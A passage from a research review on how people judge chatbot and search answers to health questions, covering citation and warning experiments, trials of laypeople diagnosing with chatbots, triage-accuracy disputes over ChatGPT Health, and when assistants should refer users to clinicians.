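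Citations can raise trust even if nobody opens them. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with citations more than answers without them. Some participants saw citations to relevant pages, while others saw random ones taken from other people's questions. The random citations gave no evidence for the answers, yet they earned more trust than no citations at all, though less than relevant ones. Five citations earned no more trust than one. The effect was small, since the number of citations accounted for less than 1% of the variation in ratings.

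People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. The researchers interpret checking as a sign of distrust, on the theory that people monitor what they do not trust. But checking could also have lowered trust, since anyone who saw a random citation's address would have had good reason to lower their rating.

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, one of whom said a link is reassuring even if nobody clicks it, because "it makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". The researchers, from the University of Copenhagen and Meta, then ran an experiment on how answers display sources and confidence. Each of 5,151 US adults looked at one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a blood pressure drug. The answer was either right or badly wrong. For example, one gave a starting dose of labetalol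 of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg. Below the answer was either nothing, a signal of high or low confidence, source icons, or source icons with a sentence about how much the sources agreed.

The type of indicator had little effect, explaining less than half of one per cent of the variation in trust. People trusted answers with source icons slightly more than answers with a confidence percentage, by about 0.16 standard deviations (0.2 is conventionally small), but not significantly more than answers with no indicator. They were also poor at telling which answers were wrong, rating the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong ones at 3.63. Once the researchers revealed which was which, trust in the two differed by 1.9 standard deviations and the indicators no longer mattered. People trusted the medical answers least, whichever indicator appeared beneath them.

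The experiment used screenshots, so participants couldn't open the sources, and it tested only the effect of seeing the icons. Ding and colleagues did find that citations increased trust, but that effect was small too, and their participants were asking their own questions. Together, the two experiments suggest that unopened citations reassure people slightly at most.

Warnings have a larger effect on trust. Chatbots commonly display a line such as "AI can make mistakes". In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) compared that line with a stronger warning in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults, who all looked at the same five sample health chats. Before seeing the chats, 384 of them read cards that each described a risk of AI answers, with an example conversation and an explanation of what was wrong with it. Their trust in AI for health information was 2.73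 out of 5, compared with 3.13 for the 116 who saw only the usual line, a difference of 0.45 standard deviations. Cards about health risks lowered trust by 0.26 more than cards about general risks. Explaining how language models come to make such mistakes had no clear additional effect.

The cards also made people less inclined to prefer a chatbot to a search engine for medical questions, by 0.29 standard deviations. Zhou and colleagues had hoped the cards would make people more confident about deciding when to use a chatbot, but they did not. A general loss of trust makes people doubt right answers as well as wrong ones. The researchers did not measure whether people checked sources. Less trusting people checked more in both of the experiments that recorded it, so the cards might lead to more checking. But those experiments compared people who already differed in trust, so they don't show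 that lowering someone's trust makes them check more. Everyone in Zhou and colleagues' experiment saw at least the usual line, so it can't show whether that line has any effect.

A friendly tone may make wrong answers more persuasive. Yazan and colleagues gave about half of their participants a warm version of the chatbot, which added emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" but gave the same facts and links. When the answer was wrong, the odds of agreeing with the warm chatbot were about twice the odds of agreeing with the neutral one (p = 0.03), though the plausible range is wide, from 1.1 to 3.9 times. The researchers found no sign that warmth changed how often people checked the sources. If this holds up, warmth does harm by changing how people judge what they have read, and adding more links would not prevent that.

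### What a citation can do without a click

Citations may help readers who never open the links, for example if they recognise a publisher's name. In 43 of the 140 Google entries in Mittal and colleagues' study, people described choosing pages by how credible they seemed, such as one from the US National Institutes of Health. No ChatGPT entry mentioned doing this. In a chat, however, publishers' names appear beside an answer the person is already reading, rather than helping them decide what to read as they do on a results page.

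There is less evidence that naming a source helps people judge an answer. None of the four designs that signalled confidence in Warren and colleagues' experiment, including one with source icons, made people noticeably better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A trusted name can also make a bad answer more convincing. If the answer had not cited the Mayo Clinic, the man with gallstones might have been suspicious of it, which would have made him safer.

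Another reply, and the one with the best support, is that other people can check sources on the reader's behalf. Nguyen and colleagues could classify 15,942 citations from 1,713 websites only because the AI systems displayed them, and the Canadian researchers who found chatbots linking to stem-cell clinics also relied on visible links. Such audits can cover far more answers than any patient would check, but they cannot cover answers without links, such as 327 of the 3,481 overviews that Agnoli and colleagues collected.

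An audit helps the woman on sertraline only if it leads a company to improve its chatbot or leads her to choose a better one. Each of these audits covers only a short period, so they can't show whether either happened. Her own checking does little for other patients, because chat answers are usually private. If she finds that a link doesn't support an answer, the next person to ask may still get the same one. On the breast cancer mailing list, a member who spotted a mistake could correct it for every reader.

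There is only weak evidence that requiring citations leads a chatbot to make fewer unfounded claims. The idea is plausible, because the chatbot would have to point to a page for each claim, but AI Overviews with citations scored no better than those without. When a system that works from good articles beats one that has none, the difference may come from the articles rather than the need to display links. A fair test would give one system the same pages twice, require citations only the second time, and compare the errors.

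## Experiments on decisions made with chatbots, search or both

In a few experiments, researchers have given people a medical problem and a tool to help them solve it, then scored their answers. In a large British experiment, people using chatbots did worse than the same models did alone.

### Ten scenarios and three chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 UK adults through Prolific between August and October 2024. Each participant worked through up to two of ten written scenarios, imagining that the symptoms were their own. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung, and each scenario included details irrelevant to the illness.

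Participants answered two questions. The first asked which health service they needed (the disposition), with five options from self-care to calling an ambulance. The three doctors who drafted the scenarios had agreed on the right option for each. The second asked participants to name every medical condition they considered relevant to their choice. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from a list compiled by four other doctors.

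Three groups got a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. Command R+ searches the web before it answers. The researchers told a control group to use whatever they would normally use at home. Most of them used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, most often the NHS's. Each of the four groups produced 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right disposition in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in under 34.5% of cases and chose the right disposition in under 44.2%. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people using the models (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13), which works out to naming one in just under half of its answers.

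The groups did not differ significantly on disposition. Across all four, 43.0% of answers were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. People in every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. With 600 answers per group, the trial could have missed a difference of a few percentage points, but probably not a ten-point difference.

In a summary on the Oxford Internet Institute's website, Bean and colleagues say that people are better off using online searches or their own judgment. That is a fair reading of the results on naming conditions, but it is too strong for the results on choosing what to do, which matters more to someone with a dangerous headache than the name of the illness. The chatbots did not help people make that choice, but GPT-4o's users were still more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

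### Where the right answers went missing

The researchers kept the conversations, so they could see at what point people lost the right answer.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions per participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 | 0.55–0.67 |

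On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, 26 percentage points less than when they were given the full scenario. Participants' answers included a relevant condition at least 34 points less often than the conversations did, so the larger drop came after the models had mentioned one.

The loss during the conversation is partly due to what people left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the first message gave only some of the important information. Seven of those 16 users added symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario left out where the pain was, how bad it was and how often it came.

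Two participants given the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The researchers present this as inconsistency because the messages were so similar, but only the person told to seek emergency care had said that the headache came on suddenly, which is a classic warning sign of such a bleed. Telling the other person to lie down was still bad advice, because the three symptoms they both described can also mean meningitis. A doctor would have asked how the headache started.

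Participants' questions may also explain some of the loss. In the direct test, the researchers asked the models to name relevant conditions, whereas some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether the symptoms could be related to stress. The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct answer and then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In one conversation with somebody in Britain, another model recommended both a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number.

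The larger loss came when people chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their answers, of which 38.7% were correct, little better than picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant said they accepted an answer because "the AI seemed pretty confident".

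The scoring somewhat exaggerates this loss. Any single match counted as correct, so a longer list had more chances to score, and someone who sensibly narrowed two possibilities to one could lose the point. The same rule applied to the control group, so it doesn't explain why that group did better.

Command R+, the only one of the three chatbots with web search, mentioned a relevant condition in conversation more often than the other two. However, its users named the fewest relevant conditions in their answers. Web search can improve a chatbot's responses, but users still have to recognise which parts matter.

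Developers cannot easily find such problems without testing with people. When the researchers replaced the participants with copies of GPT-4o playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did not struggle with the same scenarios as people did. Scores on medical exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do.

### Whether the chatbot groups could also search

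The trial's relevance to combining sources depends on whether the chatbot groups could also use other sources. They had to send the chatbot at least one message per scenario, but Bean and colleagues report no rule against using other sources. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had relied on each source. A randomly chosen control participant would have rated their reliance on search higher than a randomly chosen chatbot participant did about 70% to 73% of the time, counting ties as half. Some chatbot users therefore probably searched too, and a few people in the control group may have used a chatbot.

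Bean and colleagues therefore treat their result as the effect of telling people to use a chatbot. They did not compare a chatbot alone with search alone, or test the two together. Looking only at the chatbot users who also searched cannot show the effect of combining them, because those people chose to search and may have been more careful than the others, or more confused by the chatbot's reply.

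All three models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones are much more capable. But better medical knowledge could have done little to help people name conditions, because the models already named them correctly 94.9% of the time when given the whole scenario. To help more with this, newer chatbots would have to ask better questions or make the important suggestion harder to miss. Disposition left more room for improvement, since the models alone were right only 56.3% of the time.

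It is also hard to know how the results would differ for people who were really ill. A patient knows how her own pain feels and can answer questions that a scenario doesn't cover. But she doesn't get a written description that already includes the important symptoms, and she may be frightened.

### Finding a service instead of a diagnosis

The results for chatbots and search were closer in a smaller Australian trial, reported in *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation* (Simmich, 2025). Between November 2024 and January 2025, 97 adults in Queensland used either Microsoft Copilot, which searches the web, or Google to answer questions about health services. In one scenario, a wheelchair user has moved to a rural town and needs to know whether he qualifies for a mobility allowance and whom to phone if he struggles with English.

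Average accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot users did clearly better on two of the eight tasks. They listed an average of 4.67 of the six eligibility criteria for the allowance, compared with 3.43 for Google users, and 84% named the right service for aged care applications, compared with 58%. Google users did better at finding a phone number, a mental health centre and an agency's contact details, but these differences could be due to chance. With about 50 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only very large differences on questions with a right or wrong answer.

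The scoring may explain part of Copilot's advantage, because it gave points for correct information and took none away for mistakes. Copilot's users wrote much longer answers (a median of 158 characters, compared with 65), perhaps because they could paste in its reply. Some people in the Google group may also have seen AI Overviews, although Simmich told them to search in a private window, where the summaries did not appear at the time.

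People using Copilot also did better than Copilot alone, the reverse of the British trial's result. Copilot had scored 58.2% when Simmich pasted the questions into it two months earlier. He suggests that participants may have opened the source pages, asked follow-up questions or retried when an answer was clearly wrong, though the product may also have improved, and he had tried each question only three times. The tasks probably matter too, because the questions already contained everything participants needed to ask, and a wrong phone number is easier to spot than a wrong diagnosis.

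### What search results do to a model's answers

A developer can give search results to the model instead of asking people to use search and a chatbot together. *Search Engines, Large Language Models or Both* (Fernández-Pichel, Pichel and Losada, 2024) compared four search engines and six language models on 150 yes/no health questions, such as whether an ankle brace helps tendonitis heal. The study, which had no human participants, also tested some of the models with passages from Google's top five results.

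Of the search results the researchers checked, 60% to 70% gave the correct answer, and most of the rest gave no clear answer. Among the pages that gave an answer, 80% to 90% were right. The models generally did better than the search engines, but the older ones were sensitive to wording. An early GPT-3 model answered 76% of one set of questions correctly when it got only the question, but 48% when the researchers first added a line saying that the user was a non-expert looking for medical advice online. GPT-4 scored 86% either way on that set, but 66% on another set, even with the wording that usually worked best.

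The researchers also simulated two kinds of search user. The "lazy" user accepts the first result that answers the question, usually within about two pages. The "diligent" user reads until finding three results that answer it, usually after about five pages, and takes the majority view. The diligent user did no better, and the researchers think such a user would make poorer decisions.

If each page that answers a question is right 85% of the time and pages make their mistakes independently, the majority of three should be right about 94% of the time. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues found no such gain from comparing pages, although results further down the list were not noticeably worse than those at the top. The most likely explanation is that when the first page is wrong, the next ones tend to be wrong too. However, a language model judged which answer each page gave, and it will have misread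 some of them. The simulated users also counted every answer equally, whereas a person might give more weight to the NHS than to a shop.

Giving the models search results worked well. Fernández-Pichel and colleagues conclude that even the smallest models can reach state-of-the-art accuracy if they receive appropriate passages. The researchers told the models to compare the passages with what they had learned in training, but small models probably have the least knowledge for spotting a bad passage, even though they have the most to gain from a good one. The researchers also cite earlier warnings that off-topic passages can make a model's answers worse. In the radiology experiment described earlier, the models still agreed on the wrong answer to some questions even when they were given a carefully compiled report.

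Search results that were on topic but incorrect also severely biased people's decisions in a 2017 experiment by Pogacar and colleagues, which Fernández-Pichel and colleagues cite. Someone who searches to check a chatbot's answer and lands on the same misleading page the chatbot used would be worse off than if she had kept her doubts.

### Assistants that ask before they answer

The British trial suggests that assistants would work better if they asked users for missing details, as doctors do. Asking the woman on sertraline about her other medicines would have brought up the migraine drug.

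*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes such an assistant, which a team at Google built and tried on people with health questions of their own. The first study compared a version that answered immediately with one that asked questions for at least four turns before answering. Eight of ten people preferred the one that asked questions first, and one participant said that version was more like talking to a doctor.

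The assistant's questions are useful only if people answer them. In the second study, the assistant put its questions in the middle or at the end of long answers, and only one of ten people replied to them directly. Some did not notice the questions, and one took them as "rhetorical questions to consider". The researchers then moved the answer into a separate column, so only the questions remained in the conversation.

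In the last study, 130 people each used this assistant and an ordinary version of Gemini in random order. They found the assistant that asked questions more helpful and better tailored to their situation, but they did not prefer it for future questions. Sayres and colleagues did not measure whether its answers were more accurate. The two versions also differed in layout, so the questions may not be the only reason people viewed it more favorably.

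In *SymptomAI*, a much larger test of accuracy by another Google team, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) had 13,917 American users of the Fitbit app describe their own symptoms to one of five assistants, chosen at random and all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One let the user lead, as in an ordinary chat. Two worked through the standard questions doctors ask about symptoms, such as when they began and what makes them worse. The other two chose their own questions. Each assistant finished with a list of possible diagnoses, and the researchers checked whether the top five included the diagnosis the user reported receiving from a clinician.

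The four assistants that asked questions were on average 27.57% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Assistants that asked the standard questions were right 77.5% of the time, compared with 72.1% for those that chose their own, but this difference could be due to chance. Breda and colleagues note that the major consumer chatbots still let users lead. They may ask a question or two, but they do not require an interview before suggesting what might be wrong.

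The evidence is strong for the narrow point that asking questions improves an assistant's list of possible diagnoses, because real patients were randomly assigned to the assistants. But only 1,228 of them reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses will have been wrong or out of date. The assistants' lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. Those doctors could not ask questions or examine anyone, so the comparison is weak evidence about ordinary appointments.

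Breda and colleagues did not measure what people did with the list, and most of the right answers in the British trial were lost at that step. People who chose badly from about two suggestions may not choose better from five. An assistant that asks questions can make up for what users leave out, but it also has to make clear which possibility should worry them.

A trial at Lahore University of Management Sciences in Pakistan is designed to test both remedies. Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a directory entry for the trial, describes two groups. One gets a standard GPT-4o chatbot, and the other gets a version that first asks about the user's medical history, then lists the possible conditions, how likely each one is and what to do. Recruitment of 220 people began in July 2026, and the trial is due to finish a year later. It will not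 show how a 2026 model performs, because it uses GPT-4o, one of the models from the British trial.

### The group that is missing

The largest trial to compare a chatbot directly with search has finished, but its results do not seem to have been published. *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva) describes the design. Each of 6,360 adults in mainland China read one of 48 short cases, listed up to three possible causes and chose how soon the person needed care. They then used either DeepSeek or a search engine and answered again. According to Syfrah (2025), another copy of the registration, the trial ran from April to July 2025 and the search group could not use chatbots.

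One strength of the study is that everybody answered both before and after using their tool, so the results show how many people changed a right answer to a wrong one as well as how many corrected a wrong one. However, the researchers excluded people who finished in under three minutes in the search group and in under six minutes in the DeepSeek group. If hurried people answer worse, these cut-offs may have removed more of them from one group than from the other, which could distort the comparison. The search group was banned from using chatbots but may still have seen AI answers, since search engines increasingly show AI summaries.

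ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI in Respiratory Disease Prevention, Diagnosis, and Triage* describes a similar trial from Guangzhou. One group uses a version of GPT-4o adapted for the purpose, and the other uses only traditional online tools. The trial's registration on Syfrah lists a planned size of 2,400 people and an end date of June 2025.

| Trial | People | Chatbot group | Search group | Group given both |
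|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues, UK | 1,298 | GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ | Any usual source, mostly search | None |
| Simmich, Queensland | 97 | Copilot | Google | None |
| China, 48 cases | 6,360 | DeepSeek | Search engine, no chatbots | None |
| Guangzhou, respiratory disease | 2,400 planned | Adapted GPT-4o | Traditional online tools | None |
| Lahore | 220 planned | None | None | Both groups, with different chatbots |

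None of these trials randomly assigns people to a chatbot, to search or to both. The Lahore trial lets everyone use the web as well as a chatbot, so it can show which chatbot works better alongside search but not whether either one improves on search alone. Most people who ask chatbots about health also use search engines, so these trials don't test the combination that matters most in practice.

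A direct test would need four groups working on the same cases, using a chatbot, a search engine, both or neither. With 600 answers in each group, as in the British trial, it would have a good chance of detecting a difference of about eight percentage points in disposition. The order in which people use the tools may also matter. Someone who reads the NHS page on headaches first learns that a sudden start is important and can mention it to the chatbot. Someone who asks the chatbot first gets the names of conditions to look up. Many of the Americans who thought aloud while searching in the study by Wardle and her colleagues said they would use a chatbot this way.

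## When an assistant should send the user to a clinician or another source

An assistant can defer to a clinician by sending the user to one, or by accepting what a clinician has already said instead of giving its own answer. If the woman on sertraline asks about St John's wort, the chatbot does the first by telling her to talk to her pharmacist. It does the second if she says her doctor approved the herb and it drops its warning. A chatbot can do one without the other, either by answering her question plainly and still sending her to the pharmacist, or by dropping the warning without referring her to anyone.

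### What a clinician or a forum can add

Referral makes most sense when someone else can find out something the chatbot can't. If she had already taken the herb and felt hot and shaky, a doctor could take her temperature and test her reflexes, which she probably couldn't test herself. Overactive reflexes help to distinguish too much serotonin from flu or a panic attack. The doctor could also order blood tests, change her prescription and see her again the following week, and would have to answer for bad advice.

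Ranji writes in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* that human clinicians are currently better than AI at real-world triage, or deciding how urgently people need care. Tests on written cases tend to hide this advantage because the case writer has already asked the questions and examined the patient.

Clinicians used to have another clear advantage in their access to medical records, but that advantage is shrinking. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in July that adults in the US could connect their medical records and Apple Health data to ChatGPT. With access to hers, ChatGPT might notice the migraine drug without her mentioning it. But OpenAI warns that the connected information may be out of date, for example if it still lists a medicine the patient has stopped taking. A herb bought in a shop may never have been recorded.

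A patient forum is the better place for questions about living with a condition or a treatment, such as how long other people felt sick after starting sertraline or how they told their families. A medical examination wouldn't answer these questions. A chatbot can summarise what patients have written, but the user can ask a forum member what happened next. Forums are a poor place to find out whether two medicines are safe together, so a chatbot should choose where to send the user based on the question.

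### The cost of sending everyone to a doctor

Many people ask a chatbot about their health because they can't easily see a doctor, so telling every user to see one could avoid most blame but might not help them. In KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026), 19% of people who had used AI for this purpose said a major reason was that they couldn't afford a health professional, and 18% said a major reason was that they had no regular doctor or couldn't get an appointment. Those shares were 29% and 38% among users under 30, and 32% and 25% among users with incomes below $40,000.

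Cost looks more important in the June 2026 survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, where 22% of all US adults used chatbots partly to get health information at little or no cost. That is about two-thirds of the 34% who used them for any health reason. The questions differ, though, since people who can afford a doctor may still like a free service. Chatbot use for health was also more common among people with upper incomes (48%) than lower incomes (28%). Cost therefore can't explain most of the use, although it matters a great deal to some users.

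People also ask chatbots whether they need a doctor. In KFF's poll, 41% of users said a major reason they used one was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. An assistant that recommends a doctor to everyone does not help them decide.

In a KFF poll, 58% of those who asked AI about their mental health and 42% of those who asked about their physical health did not follow up with a health professional. Some will not have needed to, but the poll can't show how many. Younger adults were less likely than older ones to follow up and the most likely to have trouble getting an appointment, so the advice to "see your doctor" is probably least useful to them.

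Unnecessary referrals also take up appointments that other patients need. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that more than 40 million people bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT every day. If one in a hundred of them made an unnecessary appointment because they were advised to see a doctor, that would be more than 400,000 appointments a day.

### The dispute over missed emergencies

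Sending too few people to a doctor is more dangerous than sending too many. Under-triage is advice to seek less urgent care than someone needs, and over-triage is advice that is too urgent. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health, the health service OpenAI launched that January. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published the test in *Nature Medicine* in February.

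The researchers wrote 60 cases from 21 medical specialties to test ChatGPT Health. Three doctors used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. Each case had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced barriers such as having no insurance, for a total of 960 conversations. ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions. But in 51.6% of its responses to cases that the researchers counted as emergencies, it recommended something less urgent than the emergency department. In one asthma case, it described early warning signs of respiratory failure and still advised waiting.

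It made the opposite mistake too. DHInsights (2026) reports that it sent roughly 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argue that the 51.6% partly reflects how the researchers asked. The prompts resembled an exam. They told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message, forbade it to ask questions, and required it to choose one of four letters:

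- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The figure also rests on only four of the 60 cases, the ones where D was the sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. In each pair, one case included test results and the other gave only symptoms and history. Each case had 16 versions, for a total of 64 responses. Of these, 33 were less urgent than D, including 28 about asthma.

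Fraile Navarro and colleagues first wrote 17 similar cases and gave them to five leading models. The models chose the right level of care 63.6% of the time in the exam format and 70.1% when the messages were written the way a patient would write and the models could answer freely. On the asthma case, three of the five chose the emergency department in 0% to 24% of attempts when they had to give a letter, but recommended emergency care every time when they could answer in their own words.

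The researchers then gave six models the original 60 cases in four formats, and this time the freer format did not help. They withdrew their earlier claim that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Right level of care, all 60 cases | Under-triage, four emergency cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Exam format with a letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
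| Original, exam instructions removed | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The last two rows use the same messages, but the rate of under-triage is more than twice as high for free-text answers. The main reason seems to be the scoring. Two AI models converted each free-text answer into a letter, and every answer they scored below D got a C. For the ketoacidosis case without test results, the models being tested typically told the patient to check her glucose and ketones, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the levels were high or she couldn't check them. The scale has no letter for "today", so this advice got the same score as advice to wait up to two days.

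Whether that advice is a miss depends on what the patient does next. Of the free-text answers to all 60 cases, 60% made emergency care conditional on something the model didn't know, such as a glucose reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that in a real conversation the patient could reply with the reading and get firmer advice, but this requires her to take the reading and reply. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, people did not use most of the right answers the chatbot gave them, so a plan that depends on the user's next step is riskier than a plain instruction to seek emergency care now.

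The format may not explain everything, either. When the six models were given the original test word for word, they under-triaged the four emergency cases 16.7% of the time, but they were given only one of the 16 versions of each case. The fair comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers on those same versions. It under-triaged one of the four cases (25%), but four answers are too few to show a real difference. It got the asthma attack with test results wrong, while all six models chose D for that case in both attempts. Its scores imply that it also under-triaged 12 of the other 15 versions of that case, which the six models were not given. Something about the product, such as its settings or the model it ran on, may have made it more likely to under-triage asthma. Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test this directly because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia, where they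 work.

Doctors may also disagree about the asthma patient who has no test results and can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. ChatGPT Health answered C for 15 of the 16 versions. The doctor who checked the replication thought emergency care was not the only defensible answer. But that doctor was one of the replication's authors, while the three doctors in the original study worked from guidelines, so the original study's answer has somewhat more support.

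The 51.6% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies, since it comes from two illnesses and mostly from one. The evidence that it understated the urgency of asthma is stronger. The original study also found that alerts for a suicide crisis line appeared more reliably when users described lower-risk situations than when they said how they planned to harm themselves. The replication could not test those alerts because it used the models outside the product.

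### When someone has already given an opinion

Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high-risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that, in the original test, the advice also shifted towards less urgent care when someone in the case played down the symptoms, with an odds ratio of 11.7. At that ratio, a chatbot that gave less urgent advice in 10% of cases without such a comment would do so in about 57% of cases with one. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect.

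Models differ in how reliably they recommend emergency care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested two models on all 16 versions of each of two emergency cases, asthma and ketoacidosis without test results. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time. Claude Opus did so in 7 of the 16 asthma versions and 9 of the 16 ketoacidosis versions, and its answers varied particularly when someone had played down the symptoms.

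These results concern relatives and friends, whose opinions about a medical emergency are weak evidence. A doctor's opinion is much stronger evidence, so a chatbot would often be right to defer to one. But if it always deferred, it would be one of Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, and its agreement would be useless as a check on the doctor's opinion.

Suppose the woman's doctor knows that she takes sertraline and prescribes a triptan, a common type of migraine drug. The leaflets for these drugs warn about excess serotonin, so a chatbot might warn her too. But the reaction appears to be rare, and many doctors prescribe the two together after weighing the risk. The doctor is right in this case, so the chatbot can mention the warning and describe the symptoms to watch for, but it should not advise her to give up the triptan, because the doctor has already taken the sertraline into account.

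Now suppose that she has also been taking St John's wort for two weeks and never told the doctor. She tells the chatbot, "My doctor says my medicines are fine together." The doctor did say that, but about two medicines, and she is taking three products. If the chatbot accepted the doctor's judgment, it would be approving a combination that the doctor never considered. It can check by asking her whether the doctor knows about the herb. If the doctor did know and approved the combination anyway, the chatbot has two conflicting sources, which the next section covers.

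A rough calculation shows why the chatbot should usually raise its concern and send her back to a professional, rather than drop the concern or overrule the doctor. Suppose doctors miss a harmful drug combination in 20 of every 1,000 prescriptions, and a chatbot flags 90% of the harmful combinations and 10% of the safe ones. It will then flag 116 combinations, 18 of them harmful and 98 safe.

| What happens when the chatbot has a concern | Harmful combinations that get through | Safe treatments that patients give up |
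|---|---|---|
| It adopts the doctor's judgment and says nothing | 20 | 0 |
| Patients follow it and stop the new medicine | 2 | 98 |
| It tells patients to ask a pharmacist, who judges correctly | 2 | 0 |

The third policy leads to 116 conversations with a pharmacist, 18 of which prevent harm. The percentages are invented, and real pharmacists make mistakes. But as long as doctors are usually right, most of the chatbot's objections to their decisions will be false alarms, even if it detects harmful combinations fairly well. That is a strong reason for the chatbot not to overrule doctors, but it hardly justifies keeping quiet, because asking a pharmacist takes little effort.

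### What developers say their assistants should do

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 2026) describes the service as a way "to support, not replace, medical care" and says it is not for diagnosis or treatment. It lists preparing questions for an appointment among the tasks people need help with, and says doctors helped shape how urgently the service encourages follow-ups. The July announcement adds that ChatGPT can still make mistakes, and encourages people to verify important information and discuss medical decisions with their healthcare provider. However, in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues, 25% of US adults used chatbots to figure out what was causing symptoms.

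OpenAI also publishes the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The February 2025 version contained a rule called "Provide information without giving regulated advice", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists at the developer level. Businesses building on OpenAI's models can override defaults at that level, but their users cannot (OpenAI, 2025). In the Spec's example of a user who feels dizzy, the assistant should name possible causes, such as dehydration or low blood pressure, and suggest seeing a professional, but it should not diagnose the user.

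In late 2025, rumours spread that ChatGPT would no longer discuss medicine. They came from a clause in OpenAI's usage policies, quoted in Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice*, that prohibits "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement. Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health, replied that the rule was not new and that the model's behaviour had not changed. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* reached the same conclusion from OpenAI's log of policy changes. Still, the line between information and tailored advice has become harder to draw since ChatGPT gained access to medical records, because an answer based on a user's own prescriptions is tailored to that user in the ordinary sense of the word.

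In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values, two of which bear directly on referral. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), facilitating human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, while care includes following relevant professional norms. Professional norms are a reason to send the woman to a pharmacist, and agency is a reason to tell her enough to decide for herself. A reply can do both, but one that only tells her to see a professional does little for her agency.

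The new Spec also warns against replacing the user's judgment with the model's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reads it as telling the AI to warn people about a bad decision and then let them make it. On that reading, if she understands the risk and still wants the herb, the chatbot should not pretend to know what she wants better than she does. It can still ask her to speak to the pharmacist first.

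Anthropic, which makes Claude, publishes its guidance as a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with the rules of action in OpenAI's Spec. A referral rule is easy to check but can produce the same advice for a mild rash and a suspicious mole. An assistant that relies on judgment can tell them apart but may be harder to predict.

These documents describe what the companies want, and there is some evidence of what they have achieved. For OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors wrote replies to typical health conversations, with unlimited time and access to the internet but not to AI. Other doctors compared these replies with the models'. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI released to free users in May, missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals than the older models or the doctors. It also failed to ask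 for missing context less often. This suggests progress since the ChatGPT Health test in February. But the raters judged written replies, so the comparison doesn't show whether patients followed the advice, and the doctors who wrote replies could not examine anyone.

### Comparing a disclaimer with a specific referral

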